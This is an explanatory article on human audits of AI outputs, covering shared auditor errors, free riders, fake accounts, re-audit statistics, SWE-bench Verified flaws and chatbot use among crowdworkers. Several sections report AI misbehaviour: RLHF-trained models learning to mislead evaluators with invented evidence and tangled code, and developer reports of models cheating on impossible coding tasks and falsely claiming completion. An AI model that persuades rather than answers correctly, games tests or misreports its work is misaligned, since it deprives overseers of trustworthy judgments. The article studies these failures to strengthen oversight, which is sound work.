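# Human audits of AI outputs: shared errors, malicious auditors and the defences against them

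## What a human audit of AI outputs is and how it fails

In a human audit of AI outputs, people judge whether an AI system's answers, reasoning or actions are correct and safe. Developers and researchers run audits before they release a system, while people are using it, and during training, when the system learns from the judgments. Auditors range from physicians on a panel to crowdworkers paid a few pounds through a website. A verdict is one auditor's judgment of one output, in the simplest case pass or fail. A false pass accepts a wrong output, and a false alarm rejects a correct one. Counting these errors requires the ground truth, which is the correct verdict according to a method more reliable than the audit.

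### From the sample to the decision

*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit from start to finish. The researchers work for the health company Verily and tested its chatbot, which tells people with symptoms how urgently they need care. They generated 800 fictional patients and kept 772 after removing duplicates and two minors. Five physicians, drawn at random from a pool of 11 and later 13, reviewed each case. The physicians first received written instructions and did a practice round, then worked alone without seeing each other's answers.

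They first judged how urgent each case was without seeing the chatbot's advice. The most common answer became the ground truth, and ties went to the more urgent category. The team then compared the chatbot's advice with limits it had set beforehand. The chatbot understated the urgency of 6.9% of urgent cases (limit 5%) and recommended self-care in 18.4% of the cases that needed an ordinary appointment (limit 15%). Its rate of excess caution was 11.0%, well under the 30% limit. Because the chatbot exceeded two limits, the team concluded that the product needed more work.

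So far the physicians had only supplied the standard for comparison. They became auditors in the strict sense when they rated the chatbot's output. In 376 of 377 cases, a majority agreed that its list of possible conditions included at least one appropriate entry. Yet when the researchers compared those lists with the ones the physicians had written unaided, they found a common entry only 76% of the time. Part of the gap comes from the method, since a program matched the terms by spelling and the 76% counts each physician individually rather than by majority. Patwardhan and colleagues still treat the approval figure only as supporting evidence, which seems right because approving a sensible-looking list is easier than writing one.

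Few organizers have the resources to have every output judged, so most draw a sample. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which studies AI systems that make a series of clinical decisions, uses a sample of 150 events. Ten annotators each judge 45 events, so that every event is judged by three people. Having several auditors judge the same output is called redundancy. The paper uses the median of the three scores for severity and the majority answer for yes-or-no questions. A majority is one possible quorum, the share of votes needed for a decision. A more cautious organizer could require all three auditors to pass an output.

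The organizer may then hold back a release, as at Verily, or have people correct the outputs that failed. Auditors' mistakes spread furthest when their verdicts are used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect verdicts, train a second model to predict them, and adjust the AI system until the predicted verdicts are favourable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model this way and had people judge its answers to 250 questions about long texts before and after, with three minutes for each. The answers became hardly more correct, but in one set-up the rate of false passes rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, because the model had learned to defend wrong answers better, sometimes with invented evidence. The model is old, but the mechanism does not depend on its age, because the training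 rewards any output that fools the auditors.

### Who does the judging

In an in-house audit, the organizer relies on its own trained people. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a project on describing videos accurately, has three levels of them. Annotators submit work, reviewers correct it, and managers check reviewers at random and suspend any reviewer who has three serious failures.

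A paid crowd consists of people who take such work through an online marketplace. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 192 of them through the platform Prolific, at £18.16 each, to answer questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban with a chatbot's help. An open crowd consists of anyone who chooses to take part. On Chatbot Arena, for example, users type a request, read the replies of two models and vote for the better one. Wen and colleagues took some of their training data from that site.

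An expert panel is made up of people with professional knowledge of the subject. *ClinConsensus* (2026) had two panels of physicians judge the same AI answers against the same checklists. One panel had 90 physicians, most of them still in specialist training, and the other had 45 more senior ones. The paper reports substantial agreement between the panels across 82,500 decisions, but not complete agreement, so qualified physicians can still reach different verdicts. An audit can also fit more than one category. Verily's was in-house because Verily organized it, and an expert panel because experts did the judging.

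### Honest mistakes, carelessness and malice

A random error is a mistake that one auditor makes independently of the others. For example, a tired physician overlooks a wrong dose in an AI's answer, and a colleague catches it. Adding auditors averages out such errors. A shared error is a systematic mistake that many auditors make on the same output, so adding auditors of the same kind only repeats it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between mistakes that vary unpredictably and mistakes that skew in one direction, and warns that annotation errors can distort conclusions even when annotators agree closely.

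*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an example of shared error. Four physicians sorted a language model's medical answers into high and low accuracy, and lay readers recruited online judged whether the answers were valid. The readers called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. Some of the low-accuracy answers may not have been very inaccurate, because an answer could land in that group on three ratings of "maybe" without a single "no". The model was also GPT-3, which is now obsolete. But nearly all the readers erred in the same direction, and polling another hundred would have produced the same result with a narrower margin of error.

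Experts also accept wrong suggestions from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. This is usually called automation bias, which Recchia and colleagues define as the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to contrary information. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians resisted 92% of wrong AI advice when it had no supporting citation and 35% when it had one. However, the participants themselves rated whether a source supported the answer, so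 the advice they rated as supported may simply have been more plausible.

An audit can also fail through carelessness, when the auditor never looks properly. A free rider takes the pay without doing the checking, for instance by passing everything. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain why this is tempting in *TRUST*, a proposal for decentralized audits of AI reasoning. They estimate that 70 to 85% of the steps in a typical chain of reasoning are correct, so an auditor who approves every step without reading is right just as often.

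A malicious auditor gives false verdicts on purpose. An employee of a rival firm might sign up and reject correct answers, or a friend of the developer might approve wrong ones. Several malicious auditors may collude, and one person may pose as many auditors, which is called a fake-account attack or, in computer science, a Sybil attack. It is hard to know how often any of this happens. Huang and colleagues assume in their calculations that one in ten humans is hostile, but this figure is not based on a count.

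These failures need different remedies. Pay can persuade a free rider to read the answer, but it does little for someone who has read it, tried hard and found it convincing. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, and the retrained model still misled their evaluators. Recchia and colleagues told half their participants about a possible £6 bonus and saw no significant effect on accuracy, although the bonus was only loosely tied to accuracy, since it depended on whether an AI could profit from imitating the participant's questions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people correcting AI-generated labels, payments for the top performers made no meaningful difference either.

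A remedy for one failure may worsen another. Suppose an organizer tries to drive out liars by fining everyone who votes against the majority. When most auditors misjudge an output, the organizer ends up fining those who noticed the mistake.

### The case for and against a central organizer

In a centralized audit, one body chooses the outputs, writes the instructions, recruits and pays the auditors, and draws the conclusion. A decentralized audit divides these powers among parties who do not answer to one another. Huang and colleagues object that a central auditor is a "single point of failure" and say that centralized human audits are prone to both systematic error and malicious actors. Their experiment, with 15 doctoral students and ten maths problems, compared accuracy and did not simulate an attack, so it cannot settle the point. Other studies give firmer support to the claim about systematic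 error.

An audit's instructions can bias all its auditors in the same direction. In a side experiment by Shekar and colleagues, three physicians who knew which answers came from the AI rated those answers clearly below the doctors' answers, while six others who did not know saw no significant difference. Naming the source apparently shifted the whole panel, though the panel was tiny. Recruitment has a similar effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, annotators with a favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected, while sceptics corrected more, sometimes needlessly, and were more accurate overall. An organizer who recruits mostly AI enthusiasts will therefore get false passes from nearly all of them, and will see them agree.

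A single payer may also want a particular answer. Verily's staff tested Verily's product and still published two failures out of three, so a common employer does not guarantee a flattering result. It helped that they had fixed the limits before the analysis, because 6.9% might have looked acceptable if they could have chosen the limits afterwards. A separate test with its own cases offers some protection against this bias. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 clinician-written cases in 16 variants each, and found that OpenAI's health tool understated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. The cases differ from those in Verily's test, so that figure does not show that OpenAI's tool is worse.

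The argument about attacks rests mostly on logic. An attacker who bribes, deceives or pressures the one person who combines the verdicts does not need to corrupt any auditor.

A central body can still do things that a loose network cannot easily copy. It can vet people. Verily's reviewers, for example, needed American medical training, board certification and at least eight years of practice. It can also train them, though this can be expensive. In the video project, the upfront training of annotators was the largest single cost and the main reason the first release stopped at about 4,000 videos. Finally, it can keep the correct answers confidential, which matters because a test stops working once the auditors know them.

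An open scheme needs a substitute for vetting its auditors. The organizer can mix in planted test items (also called gold questions or honeypots), which are unmarked outputs whose correct verdict is already known. The organizer can also keep a reputation score, a running measure of an auditor's past reliability, and use it to weight the auditor's verdicts, set their pay or exclude them. Some schemes also require auditors to put up a deposit, called a stake, and confiscate part of it after a verdict judged wrong, which is called slashing. All three methods can be used with auditors the organizer doesn't know, as is typical in a decentralized scheme. Huang and colleagues concede that their design attracts free riders, including some who copy other people's votes. Open registration also invites fake accounts.

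Dispersing the auditors does not make them think differently. The lay readers in the study by Shekar and colleagues each worked alone and still approved the same bad answers. Decentralization removes the single target and the single set of instructions, but it reduces shared error only to the extent that the new auditors know different things or look in different places.

### A running example

The following invented case will serve to compare the defences. An AI system has answered 1,000 medical questions, and 100 of the answers are wrong. Of those 100, 30 are so plausible that every ordinary auditor passes them. On the other 970 answers each auditor is right 80% of the time, independently of the rest. On average, a single honest auditor then produces these verdicts:

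| Answers | Number | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 720 | 180 |
| Wrong, and detectable | 70 | 14 | 56 |
| Wrong, but plausible to everyone | 30 | 30 | 0 |

That makes 44 false passes and 180 false alarms. More auditors can shrink the 14 and the 180, but the 30 stay.

The invented case's 80% accuracy is generous, since evaluators in one of Wen and colleagues' set-ups misjudged 42.9% of answers even before RLHF. The case also puts all the shared error into 30 answers so that its effect is easy to follow, whereas real answers vary in how many people they fool. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 lay people five pieces of wrong medical advice from a chatbot. The share who thought the advice accurate ranged from 11% for one piece on heartburn to 36% for one on headache with disturbed vision. The researchers, not clinicians, had decided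 which advice was wrong.

Plain accuracy is a poor way to tell good auditors from bad ones. In this example, the honest auditor judges 776 of 1,000 answers correctly, while a free rider who passes everything judges 900 correctly. Suppose a malicious auditor has the list of the 100 wrong answers, passes all of them and judges the rest honestly. This auditor is right on 720, only 5.6 percentage points below the honest auditor. Chance alone easily produces a gap of that size in a sample of 50 answers.

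## Measuring the errors that auditors share

When auditors share an error, they agree, so agreement cannot reveal it. Suppose three auditors judge all 1,000 answers in the invented case. They are unanimous on only about half of the correct answers, because each auditor wrongly rejects a fifth of them, but they are unanimous on all 30 plausible wrong answers. An organizer who treated agreement as a sign of quality would trust those 30 verdicts most.

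A real audit produced a similar result. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) hired native English speakers with perfect approval records to look for errors in AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The workers did well on the usual quality checks. When the researchers inserted a reply to a different request, the workers rated it below the one next to it more than 97% of the time. Their agreement on factual errors was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In a second experiment with a similar set-up, the researchers checked a subset of the outputs themselves. They found factual errors in 20.3% of the ordinary outputs, while the workers had reported them in 4.3%.

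### Re-auditing a random sample

To find errors that auditors share, the organizer has to re-audit some of the outputs with a better method. The re-audit measures how often the first audit was wrong, and it also deters careless work. The organizer draws a random sample of finished verdicts, establishes the ground truth for each output without showing the re-auditors the first verdict, and counts the false passes and false alarms.

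Suppose the organizer re-audits 300 randomly drawn passes and finds that all of them were right. If a fraction *p* of all passes were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct passes would be (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5% for *p* = 1%. If more than 1% of all passes were wrong, the sample would therefore have contained a false pass at least 95% of the time, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper limit. When a sample contains no false passes, the limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 correct passes. One false pass among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

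This limit applies to the share of passes that are wrong. It does not tell the organizer what share of the wrong outputs the auditors let through, which also depends on how many they caught. For that, the organizer needs a sample of the rejections too. In the invented case, one auditor passes 764 answers and rejects 236. A typical re-audit would look like this:

| First verdict | Number | Re-audited | Found to be wrong answers | Estimate for all verdicts |
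|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 764 | 300 | 17 | 43 |
| Rejected | 236 | 100 | 24 | 57 |

The auditor missed 43 of roughly 100 wrong answers, which is a high miss rate even though the error rate among the answers it passed, about 6%, may sound tolerable. A hospital deciding whether to use the passed answers needs the error rate, while an organizer deciding whether to trust the auditor needs the miss rate. The same sample also includes false alarms, as 76 of the 100 rejected answers were correct.

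A small sample can give a misleading estimate of the share of passes that are false. With 17 false passes among 300, the true share could plausibly be between 3.5% and 9%. At the observed rate, an organizer who re-audited only 50 passes would have about a 5% chance of finding no false ones.

The re-audit can also separate shared errors from random ones, but only if several auditors judged each output. In the invented case, each auditor misses 44% of the wrong answers. If their misses were independent, three auditors would all pass about 9% of the wrong answers (0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44). Instead, all three pass about 31%, made up of the 30 plausible answers and the occasional detectable one. The excess over 9% measures shared error.

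### Where the ground truth comes from

This arithmetic holds only if the re-auditors can recognize a wrong output. If the 30 plausible answers fool them too, they will find only the careless misses, and a clean sample will not be evidence that the plausible errors are absent. A re-audit by more people of the same kind, working under the same conditions, therefore does little to reveal shared errors. The second method needs something that the first auditors lacked, such as more time, better tools or different knowledge.

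Wen and colleagues could rely on such differences. Their auditors had three minutes to judge an answer about a text of some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas three to five people had worked out the correct answers with no time limit. For the programming problems, their auditors wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study, while the full answer key used about 34. When no answer key exists, researchers often rely on their own careful reading. Hosking and colleagues did so, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Wen and colleagues warn that convincing wrong answers can also mislead developers who spot-check a few outputs and feel reassured.

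### SWE-bench Verified

A well-known re-audit examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers used to compare their models. The original reviewers checked whether each problem was fair, not whether an AI output was correct, and a mistake left a faulty problem in the set. The re-audit still shows how much several independent experts can miss.

In each SWE-bench problem, an AI system gets a description of a real software fault and has to fix it. A program then runs hidden tests on the solution. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers reviewing each one independently. The 500 problems kept after the review became SWE-bench Verified.

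In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified every flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not have. One problem, for instance, required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify, and a further 5.1% had other flaws.

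OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a good model kept failing them. Unfair tests are one reason a good model fails, so the 59.4% fault rate can't be generalized to the whole set of 500. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, which is at least 16% of the set.

The other 362 problems could contain more faulty tests. A search among the problems that models failed would miss a test that accepts wrong solutions, because such a test helps models pass. Memorization can also hide unfair tests by helping models pass them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and that in one of them the model's reasoning drew on the software's release notes, which named a parameter missing from the task description.

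Choosing suspicious cases is still a good way to find errors. A strong model's repeated failures gave OpenAI a clue that didn't depend on the original reviewers, which may have helped more than doubling the number of reviewers. But only a random sample would have shown how common the flaws were.

### Looking for patterns in the mistakes

Once the organizer has collected enough false passes, they can look for what those answers have in common. For example, auditors might pass 60% of the long wrong answers and 30% of the short ones. The comparison should include only wrong answers, because otherwise auditors might pass more long answers simply because more of them are right. Even then, the difference may be due to something that goes along with length, such as a difficult subject.

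An experiment gives a clearer result. The organizer changes one feature, keeps the rest as constant as possible, and shows the versions to different auditors. To test whether position matters, for example, the organizer shows half the auditors reply A above reply B and shows the other half the reverse. If the winner changes with the order, the auditors are partly judging by position.

Hosking and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on tone. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority, as if very knowledgeable. The workers did not see these instructions. They were supposed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and the median pay was over £13 an hour. These are the shares of outputs with factual errors, leaving out refusals to answer:

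| Tone | According to the workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported the fewest errors in the confident outputs, where the researchers found the most. The workers' figures are more reliable than the researchers'. The researchers checked only about 300 outputs, roughly 60 for each of the five styles, so the differences between styles in their figures rest on a few outputs. They also knew what they were testing for. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so they differed in more than tone. The models date from 2023, and current ones would probably give different percentages. The method is still useful, and the results still give good reason to suspect confident answers.

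The workers missed most of the factual errors even in outputs written in simple words, so complicated language had less effect than one might expect. They reported errors in 5.1% of the outputs in simple words and 4.4% of those full of technical terms, while the researchers found errors in 25.0% and 18.6%.

The workers also rated replies to the wrong request as less factual, although a statement about sloe gin is just as true when the question was about shoes. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression of a reply and let it influence their answers to every specific question. If so, a detailed checklist gives less protection than it seems to, because a single impression may determine all the answers.

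Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2024) report in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made users more confident in an AI's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Workers in Hosking and colleagues' study gave longer replies higher overall scores until the replies became repetitive. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. They also complained of an overwhelming mental load, which may have driven them to shortcuts. The finding about citations fits the experiment in which physicians resisted most wrong AI advice until it came with a source.

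Auditors' judgements can also depend on how an output is labelled and what kind of error it contains. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) had people and language models rate the logic of arguments attributed to humans, to AI or to both, and found that the labels swayed people more than models. People rated the logic of hasty generalizations and false dilemmas higher than that of slippery slopes and appeals to the majority, while the models were most lenient towards appeals to nature and to tradition. This difference is useful to an organizer because a second judge with other weaknesses can expose errors that people share. Asking the human auditors how sure they were would have helped less, because their confidence was about the same whether or not an argument contained a fallacy.

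*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI system's explanation of its answer helps auditors find mistakes, using 19 undergraduates and 40 competition-style maths problems. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight others with one. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% of the time with them. That difference is about four judgments out of 152, so the study does not show that explanations do harm, but it gives no sign that they helped either.

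Patterns of error can also come from the auditor, as with confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. To find these, the organizer would have to compare auditors who started from different opinions, because tabulating features of the output will not reveal them.

### When a model has trained on its auditors

A table of typical mistakes may soon go out of date if developers train the model on the auditors' verdicts. The best-known test of this is the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Besides the question-answering set-up in which false passes rose so sharply, it had two others. When the researchers trained the model to earn high scores from a predictor of Chatbot Arena votes, false passes rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. When they rewarded it for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, false passes rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

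After the model was trained, 71% of the evaluators made more errors in the first set-up, 76% in the Arena set-up and 90% in programming, although only ten people judged the programs. Laziness does not explain the increase, because the evaluators used the full three minutes on questions before and after training and spent slightly longer on programs with the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The researchers had also dismissed ten of their 45 original question evaluators after a trial phase, mostly for poor accuracy or for agreeing blindly with the model.

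After training, the errors in the model's programs were harder to see. The wrong programs had fewer clearly separated parts and more tangled logic, so the evaluators stopped reading the code and relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the full answer key.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute what these results show about ordinary training. They read the code and found that the question-answering model had been trained on drastically shortened texts. GPT-4o estimated that in about 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The program that assigned rewards did not have access to the text. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and training could only teach it to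 sound correct.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the Arena set-up with the full texts and a newer model, which they allowed to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. This result is hard to interpret because they had changed several things at once. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell back towards chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but probably not why reward rose while accuracy fell. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

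Evaluators did pass more wrong answers from the trained model, and the critique leaves that measurement intact. But it weakens the claim that normal training produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the effect in the original paper is probably much too large.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct, and had people judge 160 of the original questions. Accuracy improved, and false passes increased far less than under the imperfect rewards. Together with the critique, this suggests that a model learns to persuade mainly when the reward cannot distinguish a correct answer from a persuasive one.

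### Do mistakes collect where reviewers are weakest?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and consider AI agents that do AI safety research and are trained partly on human approval. Approval is a good guide when people can easily tell whether the work is right. But some tasks, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about how a future model will behave, have no clear criteria, and human judgment of them goes wrong systematically. On such tasks, training discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves or even rewards the ones they overlook. The remaining mistakes therefore cluster where reviewers are least likely to notice them, and the people who later check the work tend to have the same weaknesses as those whose approval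 shaped it.

The argument contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The weaker one is that training filters out the detectable mistakes. Suppose that in the invented case training removes 50 of the 70 detectable wrong answers and none of the 30 plausible ones. Of the 50 wrong answers that remain, a single auditor passes the 30 plausible ones and about four of the other 20. The auditor's miss rate rises from 44% to 68%, even though the AI makes half as many mistakes as before and the number of false passes falls from 44 to 34.

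The stronger claim is that training produces new mistakes that are harder to see, or makes the old ones more convincing, which would be a real loss. Detecting this requires comparing the same questions before and after training. Wen and colleagues did so by calculating false passes only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, and they found an increase that filtering cannot explain. Their evaluators were also not the people whose judgments had shaped the question-answering rewards, so the weaknesses carried over between groups. But this experiment used the shortened texts, and it remains the main human evidence for the stronger claim.

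Zhu and colleagues offer newer evidence from AI raters. They used these in place of people after finding moderate agreement between the two. They divide a model's answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly from the answer alone. They then show the raters the model's explanation and average the raters' accuracy over the four groups. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the model is.

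Using this measure, Zhu and colleagues followed an open model, Tulu3.1-8B, through its training. They looked at wrong answers to school maths problems that the raters had accepted when shown no explanation. The model's explanations led the raters to the right verdict on 71.7% of these answers after it had learned from examples, but on only 60.2% after further training on preferences between pairs of answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that smoother writing had removed the cues to the errors. However, the drop could also come from the choice of questions, since only wrong answers are counted and the better model gets different and perhaps harder questions wrong. The same doubt applies to their comparison of seven models, in which the most accurate tended to give the least helpful explanations.

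Bowkis and colleagues ran no experiments, and they concede that many errors in current AI research are still fairly easy to catch. They cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models make serious errors, but they include only errors the developers noticed, so they cannot show that reviewers overlook them.

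Proponents of the argument would probably accept that it has little force where a program or a later event reliably exposes the mistake, since training can then reward the truth. They would probably also accept that it weakens when the final reviewers differ enough from the people who supplied the training verdicts, though nobody has yet measured how much they would need to differ. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes the psychology of human judgment in AI training and oversight as strikingly under-examined. It shares two authors with the paper by Bowkis.

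An AI system's errors can also escape a whole panel without training pressure. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI agents make mistakes that people rarely make, and reviewers do not think to look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that someone is checking it for hidden intentions. Every reviewer could miss this mistake even if training had done nothing to hide it, and a feature such as length or tone would not reveal it.

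A false-pass rate measured on last year's model may be far too low for a successor trained on the same auditors' verdicts, so the organizer has to draw a new sample after each round of training. Each time, the organizer has to record both the number of false passes and the share of wrong outputs that the auditors missed, because filtering moves the two in opposite directions. Keeping the re-auditors' verdicts out of the training data also helps. Once a model trains on them, its remaining mistakes may increasingly be ones that the re-auditors miss too.

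## Screening out false, careless and hostile auditors

A re-audit shows how often verdicts are wrong, but not whether a false pass came from an auditor who was fooled by the AI's answer or one who lied. Organizers therefore also screen auditors to stop dishonest ones from giving verdicts. Which checks work depends on what a dishonest auditor wants.

Most of these auditors want money and don't care what the verdict is. They include free riders and people who submit a chatbot's answers as their own work. Account sellers register with a company that pays auditors, pass its identity check, and then sell or rent the account to someone who could not have opened it.

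Other people want to change the result. A developer may want to raise its own model in a public ranking or lower a rival's, and anyone who has bet on the ranking may want to shift it too. An attacker may want false verdicts to teach a model something harmful, for example that unsafe code is acceptable. These people may be willing to pay for the result they want, so making cheating unprofitable may not stop them as it stops people who cheat for money.

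### Bought and borrowed accounts

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an undercover investigation in which reporters found people in Facebook and WhatsApp groups trading accounts for Outlier, Prolific and similar companies. Outlier, which belongs to the data firm Scale AI, hires people around the world to train AI models and pays them according to local wages, so an account registered in Spain or Canada earns far more than one registered in Kenya or India.

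One reporter posed as a man living in Spain. Someone with a Kenyan phone number, who called himself Felix, asked him for his personal details to open an Outlier account in his name. Felix hid his own location behind a Spanish home internet connection, and the confirmation code went to the reporter's Spanish phone. The reporter then only had to upload his photo ID, which would have been genuine even though someone else would have done the work.

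The reporter stopped at that point, so the experiment does not show that Outlier would have approved the account. Much of the other evidence comes from the traders, who had reason to exaggerate. Felix claimed to set up ten accounts a day. Another seller took $100 for an account and never delivered it. A man who said he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for reasons he could not work out. If he was telling the truth, one person had controlled 40 accounts, but the company's checks had caught them. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. It did not directly answer whether it can be certain that the people who sign up do the work.

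Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counted at least 100 Facebook groups that offered real or fake accounts, and Facebook removed about 40 of them. It also reported, citing internal records, that Scale AI had fought such fraud and restricted users from some countries. Outside AI work, Fortune's *Black-market groups on Facebook are reportedly selling Uber and DoorDash accounts* (2025) describes a similar trade in accounts that let buyers get around background checks and driving-licence rules. A check at registration only establishes who opened the account, so an organizer has to repeat it later, without warning, to find out who is using the account.

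Someone who buys an account may still be a good auditor. One Kenyan worker told AlgorithmWatch that poor work was what got accounts suspended, and a worker who splits the earnings with an account's owner has good reason to keep the account open. But the organizer no longer knows who is judging. The person using the account may lack the owner's qualifications, and three accounts that judge the same output may belong to one person. An attacker who wants to corrupt a model's training could also buy an account.

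Futurism describes internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained about "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme to train Google's AI systems, whose contributors were supposed to be authorities in their fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, many of them submitted gibberish, false information and text written by GPT, and in many cases they still got paid.

### Answers from a chatbot

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how often paid survey participants use chatbots. In July and August 2025 they ran a short survey about drones and privacy, and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who copied a passage from the survey and pasted in one from elsewhere, pasted text at least as many times as there were open questions, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon's Mechanical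 Turk. All participants had approval rates above 98%, so a good record on the platform did not keep out chatbot users.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants in three studies between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted answers they had apparently not typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. These participants were more than twice as likely as the others to share a location with another participant, which may mean they were hiding their real one.

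Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a more reassuring study. It found a serious problem only on Mechanical Turk, where chatbots seemed to have completed 16% of the surveys. The gap between 16% and 83.7% may partly be due to the studies counting different things. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who seemed to have had a chatbot's help with a single written answer, even if only with the grammar. Their Mechanical Turk sample was also small, and 40.8% of it came from closely related internet addresses, so a few people with several accounts each could have raised the figure. The two Prolific estimates are closer together. All these figures come from surveys and behavioural research, and the rate among people who audit AI outputs could be quite different.

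Chatbot answers can harm an audit even when they are fairly accurate, because they resemble one another. Xu and Malkin scored how similar written answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Suspected chatbot answers averaged 0.535 against one another, and the other answers averaged 0.347. When the survey asked whom participants would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153 participants.

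Three auditors who consult the same chatbot give the organizer no more information than one. In the invented case, three honest auditors who are each right 80% of the time and decide by majority pass about 10% of the detectable wrong answers, because two of them have to make the same mistake independently. If all three copy a chatbot that is also right 80% of the time, they pass 20%, the same as a single auditor. Chatbot users would form the majority in about 2% of randomly drawn groups of three if they made up 8% of auditors, as on Prolific, and in 93% if they made up the 83.7% that Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk. A chatbot closely related to the system under audit may also miss that system's mistakes.

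Accuracy tests may fail to expose auditors who use chatbots. The participants flagged in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rest, so planted test items might favour them. Xu and Malkin found the opposite on a simple reading question, which 67.4% of suspected chatbot users answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. The researchers suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions. Screening out fast responses would not have helped, since suspected chatbot users took longer on average.

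Keystroke records give more direct evidence, but a pass-or-fail verdict takes only a click, so there is no typing to record. To use them, an organizer has to ask for a written reason with at least some verdicts. Even then, the method misses anyone who reads the chatbot's verdict on another screen and puts the reason in their own words.

Blocking copy and paste had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, their estimate of chatbot use fell to at least 27.5%. But 29.4% of the participants now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. The block seems to have led some chatbot users to give such answers instead. Another 13.7% left no keystroke records, probably because they had tampered with the survey page. A polite request is simpler, and none of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked not to use AI were flagged. But the comparison group had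 only four suspected users, so the difference could be due to chance.

AI agents that operate a web browser could complete an audit without copying any text. Xu and Malkin found no such agents in their 2025 data, so they tested agents from three providers. The agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people. It is therefore worth asking auditors directly whether they are AI, but a determined cheat can look for an agent that answers falsely.

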